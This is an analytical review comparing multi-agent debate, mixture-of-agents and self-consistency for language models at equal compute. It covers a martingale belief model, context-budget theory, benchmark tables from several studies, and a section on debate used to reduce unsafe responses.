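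After each round, an agent counts how often each answer appeared among the responses it read, including its own, and adds the counts to its weights. Suppose five identical agents each have a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so their belief in the correct answer is 60%. If four of the five answer correctly, the weights become 10 and 5, and the belief rises to 67%. If only two do, the weights become 8 and 7, and the belief falls to 53%. On average three answer correctly, which gives weights of 9 and 6 and leaves the belief at 60%.

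The general proof is just as short. Let a be the weight on the correct answer, A the total weight, p = a/A the belief, and n the number of responses the agent reads. Since the agents are identical, each response is correct with probability p, so np of them are correct on average. The expected belief after the update is

E[p′] = (a + np)/(A + n) = (pA + pn)/(A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. If every agent reads every response, all the agents make the same update and remain identical, so the proof applies again in the next round. An agent's expected belief in the correct answer therefore stays at its starting value, however long the debate lasts.

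This theorem concerns a single agent's belief, so the accuracy of the team's vote can still change. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before any exchange and 67.5% of the time after one. The exchange leaves all five agents with the same belief, which has moved randomly above or below 60%. A fall in that belief lowers the vote's accuracy more than an equal rise increases it, so the random movement slightly reduces accuracy on average.

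Agents could make better use of the counts than this model assumes. If each agent adopted the most common of the five answers, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, and the belief would no longer be a martingale. But the agents would then all agree, and their final vote would repeat the initial vote. To beat the initial vote, agents need more from the debate than counts, such as an argument that exposes a mistake.

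### How well the model fits real debates

Real agents read each other's reasoning as well as their answers, so the assumption that only counts matter is the model's weakest part. Choi and colleagues tested its prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds of decentralized debate. For Qwen, accuracy barely moved on four of the seven tasks. It fell on the other three:

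| Qwen2.5-7B | Single-agent baseline | Debate round 1 | Debate round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |

On the two maths tasks, the biggest drop is between the baseline and the round 1 debate score. The round 1 scores are too far below the baseline to be for the initial answers, so they were probably measured after the first exchange. If so, reading other agents' solutions made Qwen much worse at arithmetic, which the theoretical model does not predict. Llama had a similar drop on GSM8K, from 73.9% to 65.5%. The cause of these drops is unclear, but they help explain why debate did so much worse than the vote on maths.

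Choi and colleagues also tested the model more directly, using sparse debates on formal logic. They ran the next round five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy after it with the accuracy before it. The largest of the six differences was 2.3 points. This supports the model for single rounds on one task, although small losses can still add up over several rounds.

The theorem also requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This can fail if agents read different responses. Suppose three agents stand in a line, each reads only itself and its neighbours, and each starts with a weight of 1 on the correct answer and 1 on a wrong answer. If only the first agent answers correctly, their beliefs in the correct answer become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent reads all three, whose average is 38%, so its expected belief falls from 40%.

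Teams of different models can also violate the condition, because a weak agent that reads stronger ones should improve. For this case, Choi and colleagues prove only that the team's pooled belief is a martingale if every agent reads all the others and all agents have the same total weight. The weak agents' expected gains are then offset by the strong agents' expected losses. But this result again assumes that a good argument has no more influence than a bad one.

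### Pushing agents towards correct answers

If agents drift towards right and wrong answers equally, a debate needs a way to favour the right ones. Choi and colleagues first tried freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. This raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. On formal logic, the score for five rounds of decentralized debate rose from 50.0% to 68.3%.

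This intervention needs the answer key, as did the self-correction methods that stopped revising once the answer was correct. It shows how much a debate could gain from a perfect checker, but independent sampling would also gain from one, so a plain vote is no longer the right baseline.

The other two interventions replace the answer key with the majority answer. In one, an agent keeps its response if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise generates a new response. Both raised the average of a two-round decentralized debate from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the vote. These agents improve by following the vote more closely, so the debate uses extra compute to approach a result that was available before it started.

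### Does reading other agents' reasoning help?

Debating agents see their peers' responses and also get another attempt at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* separates these two effects with two controls. In the isolated-revision control, each agent revises its own answer alone. In the other, agents read reasoning that their peers wrote about unrelated problems. If the content of relevant arguments helps, debate should beat both controls.

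Each team had ten copies of a model. The paper counts the initial answers as the first of three rounds, so each agent revised its answer twice and the team produced 30 responses per question. All three methods ended with a vote over the ten final answers. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of five difficult MMLU subjects. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions. Every other test used 100 questions, and all tests had three runs.

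| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated revision | Tokens, debate | Tokens, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
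| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Isolated revision beat debate in every row, and debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Qwen and Ministral, debate was significantly worse than the better of the two controls on both tests. Llama's differences could be due to chance. (Ten agents writing one answer each would account for all the output tokens, so the counts probably cover only the last round.)

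Even unrelated reasoning did better than debate in five of the six rows. Its coherent text may have reminded agents of useful arithmetic steps or the required format. But agents gained nothing measurable from reading about the problem they were solving. The program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, though, so agents may have missed the part of an argument that would have convinced them.

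The large gains over one answer need a separate explanation. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten initial answers was correct for only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote over them could not have scored higher than that. Isolated revision reached 61.0%, so the second and third attempts must have been much better than the first. Part of the reason may be that the initial prompt required concise answers of at most four lines, and the revision prompt dropped that limit. Comparing a debate only with the initial answers would have credited this improvement to the debate.

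#### How the teams went wrong

Ministral's failure on GSM-Hard was the most severe. After reading its peers' responses, an agent with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time, while an agent with a wrong answer corrected it only 11% of the time. In the 100 cases where isolated revision succeeded and debate failed, an average of 4.8 of the ten agents had been right before the debate started.

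The other models lost less. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents abandoned 12.9% of their correct answers and fixed 18.9% of their wrong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out because about 60% of the agents were right, so they had more correct answers to lose. Roughly 0.129 × 60 = 7.7% of agents went from right to wrong, and 0.189 × 40 = 7.6% went from wrong to right. The same calculation gives losses of 9.4% and gains of 8.9% for Llama, and losses of 8.7% and gains of 7.3% for Ministral. The martingale model predicts this near-cancellation. Qwen on GSM-Hard is an exception. Its agents fixed about twice as many answers as they spoiled, but isolated revision still led to a better vote.

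Debate also made the agents' answers more alike. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's agents agreed on the team's answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after isolated revision. For Llama, the figures were 79.6% and 64.0%. Accuracy was lower after debate despite the greater agreement. Debate also left teams without the correct answer more often. At least one Qwen agent had it on 74.3% of the questions after debate, compared with 87.7% after isolated revision.

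*The Cost of Consensus* attributes much of this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others regardless of the truth. It mainly measures sycophancy by how often an agent's answer matches its peers' most common answer from the previous round, a rate that reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. That rate overstates the problem because it includes agents that already had the majority answer and agents that found a good reason to switch. The comparison with isolated revision is better evidence.

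The paper also measures the gap between how often at least one agent has the correct answer and how often the vote selects it. After debate, Llama's gap on MMLU-Hard was 24.3 points, which the paper treats as a failure of consensus. But after isolated revision the gap was larger, at 41.7 points, and accuracy was slightly higher. With ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often pick the right letter by luck, so a large gap doesn't mean that the agents worked out the answer and then lost it in the vote.

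#### Changes to the set-up

Having each Qwen agent read two peers instead of nine cut the tokens by more than half and hardly changed accuracy. Agreement was even higher among debating teams that used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. It averaged 96.5% on GSM-Hard, and the teams never changed their collective answer in the last round. They scored 58.6%, against 63.0% for isolated revision.

Debate came out ahead in a few of the paper's additional tests. At a higher temperature, Qwen scored 61.7% on MMLU-Hard with debate and 60.0% with isolated revision, a difference that could easily be luck. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 90% on MMLU-Hard with debate, 87% with isolated revision and 86% with a vote over its initial answers. On GSM-Hard, its debate score was slightly below the other two. Debate's largest win came from a mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents, which scored 62% on GSM-Hard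 with debate and 50% with isolated revision. This result is striking because both models did much worse in debates with their own copies, but it comes from one run on 100 problems, and the same team scored lower with debate than with isolated revision on MMLU-Hard.

Output limits can also make debate look worse than it is. On MMLU-Hard, with a limit of 350 tokens per answer, Ministral scored 40.7% with debate and 67.0% with isolated revision. Seeing its peers' answers made its responses longer, and by the last round 82% of them had run out of tokens before giving an answer in the required format. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens shrank the gap from 26.3 points to the 3.3 in the table.

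### Reading uses up room to reason

Nguyen and colleagues built a theory around this kind of shortage. They assume that each agent has a window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. The question takes q tokens, each peer's message takes m, and fixed instructions take c. In a team of n agents, the room left for an agent's own reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c.

Every additional agent adds a vote but takes m tokens of reasoning away from all the others. To find where this stops being worthwhile, Nguyen and colleagues measured how accurate a single agent is when they limit its output to g tokens. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve,

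b(g) = p_max × g^κ/(g^κ + g₀^κ),

where p_max is the agent's accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which it reaches half of that, and κ sets how steep the curve is. Accuracy is close to zero when a solution doesn't fit, rises quickly around the usual solution length, and then levels off. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, g₀ is 256 tokens, close to the median solution length of 264.

If a fraction w of an agent's wrong answers fall on the most common one, the correct answer leads it by δ = b − w(1 − b). The theory multiplies this lead by the square root of the effective number of votes, which correlated errors keep below the actual number. The best team size is the n that maximizes

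S(n) = δ(n) × √[n/(1 + r(n − 1))],

where r is the error correlation between agents. The second factor grows more and more slowly as the team gets larger. The first factor shrinks and eventually reaches zero, because the agents run out of room. If adding an agent helps at first, the product must therefore peak somewhere in between.

The table shows this calculation for Qwen on GSM8K with a 2,000-token window. The values q = 128, p_max = 87.4%, κ = 6.9, r = 0.35 and w of about 0.4 are measured or fitted, and m = 320 and c = 64 are the experiment's settings.

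| Agents | Tokens left to reason | One agent's accuracy | Effective votes | S(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87% | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87% | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 528 | 87% | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 17% | 2.2 | −0.24 |

Five agents is the best group size. A sixth adds only 0.1 effective votes and leaves each agent with too few tokens for a typical solution, so a wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote.

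#### Why the vote has an advantage

Self-consistency avoids this trade-off because its samples read only the question. Each sample has W − q − c tokens for reasoning, however many samples there are. In the theory, more reasoning tokens never lower accuracy, so each sample's answer is at least as accurate as a debating agent's initial answer. With the same number of votes and the same correlation, the overall vote is at least as accurate too. The proof subtracts the tokens needed to read peers' answers from each agent's reasoning budget from the start, even though agents don't need them for their initial answers.

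Debate can still win if reading peers makes agents better reasoners. Suppose it raises their maximum accuracy by d, and let φ(g) = b(g)/p_max be the share of the maximum that an agent reaches with g tokens. Debate then needs

(p_max + d) × φ(g_debate) > p_max × φ(g_vote).

In the example with five agents, d needs to be only about 0.6 percentage points, because 528 tokens are nearly enough for full accuracy. With six agents, the required gain would push the maximum accuracy above 100%, which is impossible however good the arguments are.

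Nguyen and colleagues estimated d by giving agents plenty of room and comparing their second answers with and without one peer's response. Reading the response lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, but raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3 and 4.1. Arguments can therefore help some models enough to outweigh a small loss from reading them, but the benefit isn't reliable, and the theory doesn't predict which models will get it.

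#### The 980 comparisons

The main test covered 980 settings, combining five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four benchmarks, seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and seven team sizes from two to eight agents. In each setting, self-consistency and debate had the same window and the same number of agents. Debating agents answered once and revised once, so debate made twice as many calls.

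Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 915 settings (93%), though many of its leads were small. It was significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%, while the other 42.5% showed no significant difference. A single agent did at least as well as debate in 47% of the settings.

Debate scored lower than self-consistency mostly because of teams that were too large for their window. Over all settings, self-consistency averaged 69.3% and debate 55.0%, a gap of 14.3 points. When Nguyen and colleagues used the best debate size for each window and gave self-consistency the same number of samples, self-consistency averaged 69.4% and debate 67.8%, a gap of 1.6 points.

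Some of those teams could hardly have worked. In a team of eight agents with 320-token messages, each agent has 2,240 tokens of peer text to read, which doesn't fit into a 1,200-token window. In such cases, the program gave each agent at least 64 tokens to write in, far too few for most solutions. On GSM8K, ten of the 49 combinations of window and team size fell below that minimum. With a 1,200-token window, self-consistency led by an average of 42.0 points across all the tests, but by only 13.7 when Nguyen and colleagues left out the settings that hit the minimum.

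So the 93% figure is good evidence about debate in small shared windows, and much weaker evidence about debate in general. If each agent has a separate output allowance or a very large window, so that reading doesn't reduce the room for reasoning, the theory no longer predicts a best team size or a collapse. Reading still takes time and costs money, but it doesn't cut solutions short. The models in the test also wrote short solutions, with g₀ between 137 and 478 tokens. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens could have the same problem in a much larger window, especially if its peers read all of that reasoning.

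Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of larger context windows by running Qwen on GSM8K with windows of 6,000 to 32,000 tokens. Debate and voting scored within 0.7 points of each other, and neither led consistently. At 32,000 tokens, both did best with 21 agents, where debate scored 93.9% with 42 calls and voting scored 93.7% with 21.

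## When does a multi-agent method win at equal compute?

The strongest evidence for multi-agent methods at matched compute comes from Wunderlich and colleagues. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, each with up to ten options. They tested 34 configurations covering self-consistency, debate, mixture-of-agents and self-refinement, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Every agent used the same model, so any gain came from sharing drafts rather than mixing models.

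| Method | Best setting | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, one exchange | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Each score is the method's best within about 20 times the estimated compute of one chain of thought. Self-consistency had levelled off by then, scoring no higher with 20 samples than with 10. Self-refinement used more compute than a single answer and scored lower.

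A much smaller mixture, with three drafts and one call to merge them, scored 70.1%, 1.4 points more than a vote over ten samples. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency only for budgets up to about three times that of a single chain of thought.

### Luck, selection and the cost estimate

With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin on a difference between two independent scores is about 4.0 points. Mixture-of-agents leads self-consistency by 2.7 points and debate leads it by 1.3, so both leads are within the margin. However, the methods answered the same questions, which allows a paired test. In that test, the mixture's lead would be significant if exactly one of the two methods was right on fewer than about 19% of the questions, which is plausible. Debate's lead would be significant only if that share was below about 4%, which is not plausible.

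The multi-agent methods also had more chances to score well than voting did, because the experiment included about 15 settings of mixture-of-agents and 12 of debate, but only three vote sizes (5, 10 and 20 samples). Suppose all the settings were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 15 would then beat the best of three by 0.9 points on average. That is a third of mixture-of-agents' lead over voting, and the same effect could explain more than half of debate's lead.

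The pattern across settings is harder to attribute to luck. On MMLU-Pro, mixtures did best when they had one more model than layers. Wunderlich and colleagues then tested this rule with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and on a second benchmark, BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In both cases, two of the three settings that followed the rule were on the Pareto front.

The compute estimate favours methods that read a lot. It uses formulas for running time, and with the hardware figures chosen, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. At commercial prices, reading a token costs closer to a fifth as much as writing one. With the 200-token question and 300-token answers used earlier, a mixture of five models and four layers would take as much estimated time as a vote over 20 samples, cost as much money as a vote over 25, and use as many total tokens as a vote over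 49. This bias probably didn't decide the result, though, because extra votes had already stopped helping.

The formulas also assume that the hardware always generates 16 texts at once, which is more realistic for a busy server than for a user with a single question.

### Harder questions and a second benchmark

Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro questions by how many of 20 chain-of-thought answers to each were right. They called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers were right and hard if fewer than 25% were.

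| Compute, relative to one chain of thought | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5 | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 | 95.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| 10–15 | 96.0% | 62.1% | 14.2% |
| 15–20 | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, multi-agent gains persist particularly on more complicated tasks. But the figures by difficulty average all the methods, so they show only that extra compute helps more on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. They can't show whether a mixture gains more than a vote on hard questions.

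On BBH, mixtures again made up much of the Pareto front, but all the methods scored between about 83% and 87%. The margin of error on a difference between two scores is about 3 points, so BBH supports the ranking only weakly.

### Why other studies found the opposite

Most of the negative results concern debate, and the clearest win here is for mixture-of-agents. A 1.3-point lead for debate is compatible with the ties other researchers found.

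The settings differed too. Huang and colleagues tested one debate design, with three agents and two rounds, on grade-school maths. The best debate on MMLU-Pro had more agents and only one exchange. Further rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with larger groups.

The combination of model and benchmark may also matter. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, Du's debate method beat self-consistency, 57.1% to 53.3%. Ferreira and colleagues tested mostly smaller models and found no such lead on average. But model size can't be the whole explanation, since mixtures also did well with the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

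The mixture was not compared with isolated revision, which matched or beat debate in *The Cost of Consensus*. Self-refinement is a similar control, and its poor score suggests that rewriting alone did not produce the mixture's gain. But self-refinement revises one draft repeatedly, whereas the fairest control would revise several drafts separately and then take a vote.

### Two controls for mixed teams

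Teams of different models need two baselines. One samples the team's best model repeatedly, and the other takes a vote across the same models, in the same proportions, without any exchange. If all three methods get equal compute, the team's lead over its best model splits into two parts:

team − best model repeated = [team − vote across the models] + [vote across the models − best model repeated]

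The first bracket is the contribution of the exchange and the second is the contribution of mixing. A team can beat the average score of its members just by relying on its better member, so that average is not a fair baseline.

Zhang and colleagues used such an average for Heter-MAD, which mixes models in existing debate designs. Each agent response comes from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random with equal probability. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

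| Debate design | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du's debate | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models yields relative gains of 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two single-model versions. Compared with the GPT-4o-mini version, mixing added 2.4 points to Du's debate method, 2.3 to Exchange-of-Thought and 0.3 to ChatEval, but lowered AgentVerse's score by 1.7. A single chain of thought from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0%, higher than all four mixed teams.

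Mixing looks better once the agents also get the instruction to think step by step. On the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, Du's debate with this instruction averages 80.5% with GPT-4o-mini alone and 82.1% with both models. Self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini averages 80.4%. The mixed debate beat it on six of the seven, with the largest lead on MMLU, at 87.3% to 82.1%. (Llama's own vote scored 83.7% there.)

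This is a real win over repeated sampling of the better model, but the comparison lacks a control that votes over chain-of-thought answers from both models. Zhang and colleagues found that the mixed team often succeeded on questions that only one model's debate had solved, but pooled votes might recover many of the same answers. When Ferreira and colleagues ran this control with smaller models, the votes beat the debates by about a point. A 2026 study cited by Nguyen and colleagues gives some reason to expect exchange to work better in mixed teams, since mixed panels made less harmful revisions than panels of one model.

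### Mixing models or sampling the best one

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a control called Self-MoA, which keeps the merging step of mixture-of-agents but takes all the drafts from the best single model. They compared six drafts from WizardLM with one draft from each of six models, using the same aggregator to merge the drafts in both cases. They ran this comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark of open-ended requests that Wang and colleagues used to introduce mixture-of-agents.

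| Method | Calls | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM alone | 1 | 53.1% |
| Six models, merged | 7 | 59.1% |
| Six WizardLM drafts, merged | 7 | 65.7% |
| Six models, three layers | 13 | 65.4% |
| Six WizardLM drafts, most consistent one chosen | 7 | 60.2% |

Repeated sampling of the best model beat the mixture by 6.6 points at equal calls and matched a mixture that used almost twice as many. Passing text between calls still helped in this test. In the last row, a model that read the six WizardLM drafts and wrote a new answer scored 5.5 points higher than one that only chose the draft most consistent with the others.

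#### Specialists

Combining different models should help most when each has a different strength, so Li and colleagues combined a general model, a coding model and a maths model in 13 proportions, with six drafts each time. They tested the combinations on MMLU, a code-reasoning test called CRUX, and MATH.

Self-MoA, which samples one model repeatedly and merges the answers, beat all 13 mixtures on every task when it used the right specialist for each. On CRUX and MATH, the mixtures also scored below a single answer from the specialist. The best mixture scored 47.0% on CRUX, compared with 49.5% for the coding model's single answer. The general model merged the mixtures' answers, which may explain some of this gap, but Self-MoA used the same model for merging and scored 50.8%.

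That comparison assumes that the user knows which kind of question is coming. To remove this advantage, Li and colleagues used the coding model for all six drafts on all three tasks, and its average score was 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures had higher averages, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other 11 had lower ones. Such small leads for the best of 13 attempts are weak evidence for mixing.

Mixing models can still protect against choosing the wrong one. Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B each score about 66% on MMLU alone. Merging six drafts gave 69.0% with Qwen, 71.3% with Llama, and 70.7% with an even mixture of the two. The mixture scored lower than Llama's drafts but higher than the 70.1% expected from picking one of the two models at random.

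#### Quality and diversity

Li and colleagues also estimated how much quality and diversity matter, using about 70 sets of drafts per task. They fitted

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the accuracy of the merged answer, q is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts, and d is the effective number of distinct drafts. Both q and d are in standard deviations, so their coefficients are comparable.

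| Task | Quality, α | Diversity, β |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

At equal quality, more diversity is associated with higher accuracy, but quality has the larger effect on all three tasks. Adding a weaker model usually increases diversity but lowers quality. In a related test, Li and colleagues merged 30 Qwen drafts on MMLU, then added a second model. Adding the equally good Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding the coding model, which is about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5%.

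Wunderlich and colleagues also found that weak members lowered accuracy. Replacing two of the five 70-billion-parameter proposers in their largest mixture with 8-billion-parameter ones reduced accuracy from 71.4% to 67.5%. Three large proposers in two layers, with no small models, scored 70.1% with far fewer calls. A strong aggregator did not make up for weak drafts either. Accuracy was 52.9% with five small proposers and a large aggregator, compared with 69.6% with large proposers and a small aggregator.

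### Safer responses through debate

Multi-agent methods may also have benefits other than accuracy. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) uses debate to make models respond more safely to harmful requests. Three different models each write a response, read the others' responses and revise twice. In the strongest version, GPT-4o-mini asks them probing questions between rounds. The safety classifier LlamaGuard then labels every response safe or unsafe.

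The main baseline was self-critique, in which each model revises its own response using written safety rules. It produces about 35% fewer tokens per turn than debate, so Asad and colleagues gave it extra revisions until the total output was about equal. Debate still produced safer responses. Qwen3-8B needed up to nine revisions to approach what debate achieved in three rounds, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving after the third. (Matching output leaves out the text that debaters read.)

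The comparison depends heavily on whether the debates used a memory. When LlamaGuard finds an unsafe response, another model writes a lesson about it, and agents receive relevant lessons with later requests. The table shows the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, for two teams of three models.

| Method | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-revision, no rules | 32.9% | 37.0% |
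| Debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Debate with a questioner and written lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% |

Without the memory, debate lost to self-critique on HarmBench but won on CoSafe, a set of less direct requests within conversations. The margin on CoSafe was 4.5% to 8.1% for the first team and 5.8% to 11.2% for the second.

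Memory also worked without any exchange between debaters. In a separate test of the first team, lessons cut the single-round rate of unsafe responses from 36.8% to 16.5%, while three rounds of debate without lessons cut it only to 28.9%. The lessons come from the same classifier that grades the results, so they give the debaters information about the grading that self-critique lacks. Asad and colleagues did not test self-critique with the same memory, which would show what debate adds.

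The comparison of plain debate with self-revision gives the cleanest evidence that exchange between models helps, since neither method uses rules or lessons. Debate lowered the first team's rate by 4.1 points and the second's by 2.3, but the less safe models got most of the benefit. In the first team, Mistral's rate fell from 48.5% to 37.2%, while the rate of Llama, the safest member, rose from 19.1% to 21.3%. A user who could choose the model would do better with Llama revising alone than with the average debater.

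Asad and colleagues also compared debate with five independent responses from each model in the second team. If a request counts as unsafe only when all five of a model's responses are unsafe, the unsafe share is 29.7%, about the same as the 28.9% for debate with a questioner. Picking out a safe response from the five would require a reliable checker. The debate figure includes the first responses, which agents write before reading anyone else's, so it understates how safe the final responses are.

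This test keeps the three models separate, so it doesn't include selecting or voting across all their independent responses. With a perfect checker, selecting from the pooled responses would fail only when every response was unsafe. The failure rate could not exceed 28.8%, the lowest rate for any one model, and would probably be lower.

Larger models also became safer over three rounds of debate. Grok-4's unsafe share fell from 5.5% to 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.0% to 1.3%, but that experiment had no self-revision control.

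### Which conditions the wins share

Good drafts matter in all the successful mixtures. Self-MoA gets every draft from the strongest model, and Wunderlich and colleagues did best with large models throughout. Heter-MAD beat self-consistency on average only after its agents had a better prompt. The most efficient winning methods also involve little exchange. They produce several drafts in parallel, then merge or revise them once. However, the highest MMLU-Pro score came from a mixture with four layers.

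The wins on MMLU-Pro and AlpacaEval used copies of one model to write the drafts, so using different models is not a condition that all the wins share. The tasks also vary, and include exam questions, open-ended requests and harmful prompts. Some wins also rely on a feature specific to the method, such as RedDebate's memory or the tuned level of agreement in the debates that Smit and colleagues tested.

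None of the controlled wins came from a model that reasons at length before it answers, a shared condition that may matter more for current models. Wunderlich and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models, and Asad and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could because it used up much of the 512-token limit on each response. A model that already drafts and checks several approaches within one response may gain less from reading other drafts.

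## Is one long chain of reasoning a stronger baseline than many agents?

With the same compute as a debate, a single model can take a vote over short samples. If it was trained to reason at length, it can instead use all the compute on one chain of thought, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Unlike independent samples, later steps in the chain can build on earlier ones.

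On some problems, one long chain of reasoning is far more accurate than a vote over many short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a puzzle in which a shuffled list of links forms two separate paths of length L. The task is to find which of two endpoints is on the same path as a given starting point. A reasoner that looks up one point's neighbours at a time can always solve the puzzle with L − 1 lookups. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, so voting over many of these short attempts doesn't improve accuracy.

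Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent samples with attempts that build on earlier ones, using five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. At equal tokens, building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of configurations. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that a program extended past the point where the model would have stopped.

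*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that the stronger baseline at large budgets depends on two error rates. If there are only two possible answers, a vote's error rate approaches the share of questions that the model gets wrong on most short attempts. A long chain's error rate approaches the level at which more thinking no longer helps. For example, the long chain eventually wins if its rate approaches 8% and the vote's approaches 12%, but loses if those rates are swapped.

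### Five team designs with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the long-chain baseline by giving a single agent the whole budget of thinking tokens in one call and dividing the same budget among the agents in a team. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue, which both require a model to combine several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

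The five teams worked as follows:

- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into ordered steps, and each worker does one step and passes on its output.
- **Subtasks:** a planner creates independent subtasks, which workers solve in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, each then criticises and improves the other's answer, and a judge picks one.
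- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks the best answer.

In the first three designs, an aggregator writes the final answer. The ensemble resembles self-consistency, but its judge selects an answer instead of counting votes, so the experiment has no majority-vote baseline. The debaters also pass on only their final answers, which makes the debate design a poor test of whether arguments help.

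The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two datasets.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
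| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at every token limit from 500 up, though at 10,000 three of the teams nearly match it. But the single agent usually stopped long before reaching the higher limits. Working alone on FRAMES with a limit of 10,000, Qwen used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%. In a debate with the same limit, it used 4,061 and scored 24.0%. A debate limited to 2,000 tokens used 1,944 and scored 23.2%, so Qwen scored higher alone than in either debate while using fewer thinking tokens.

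Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. On MuSiQue, its debates scored 44.4% with 661 thinking tokens, while the single agent scored 42.8% with 1,522. That lead could be due to chance, but debate beat the standard single agent on this dataset at every limit. The claim that a single agent is best or tied for best is therefore more accurate for the averages than for each model.

The paper's confidence intervals are also too narrow to use for deciding which results are ties. The paper reports an interval of 26.0% to 27.1% for Qwen's single-agent score of 26.0% on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, but the usual formula gives a margin of about 2.5 points on either side.

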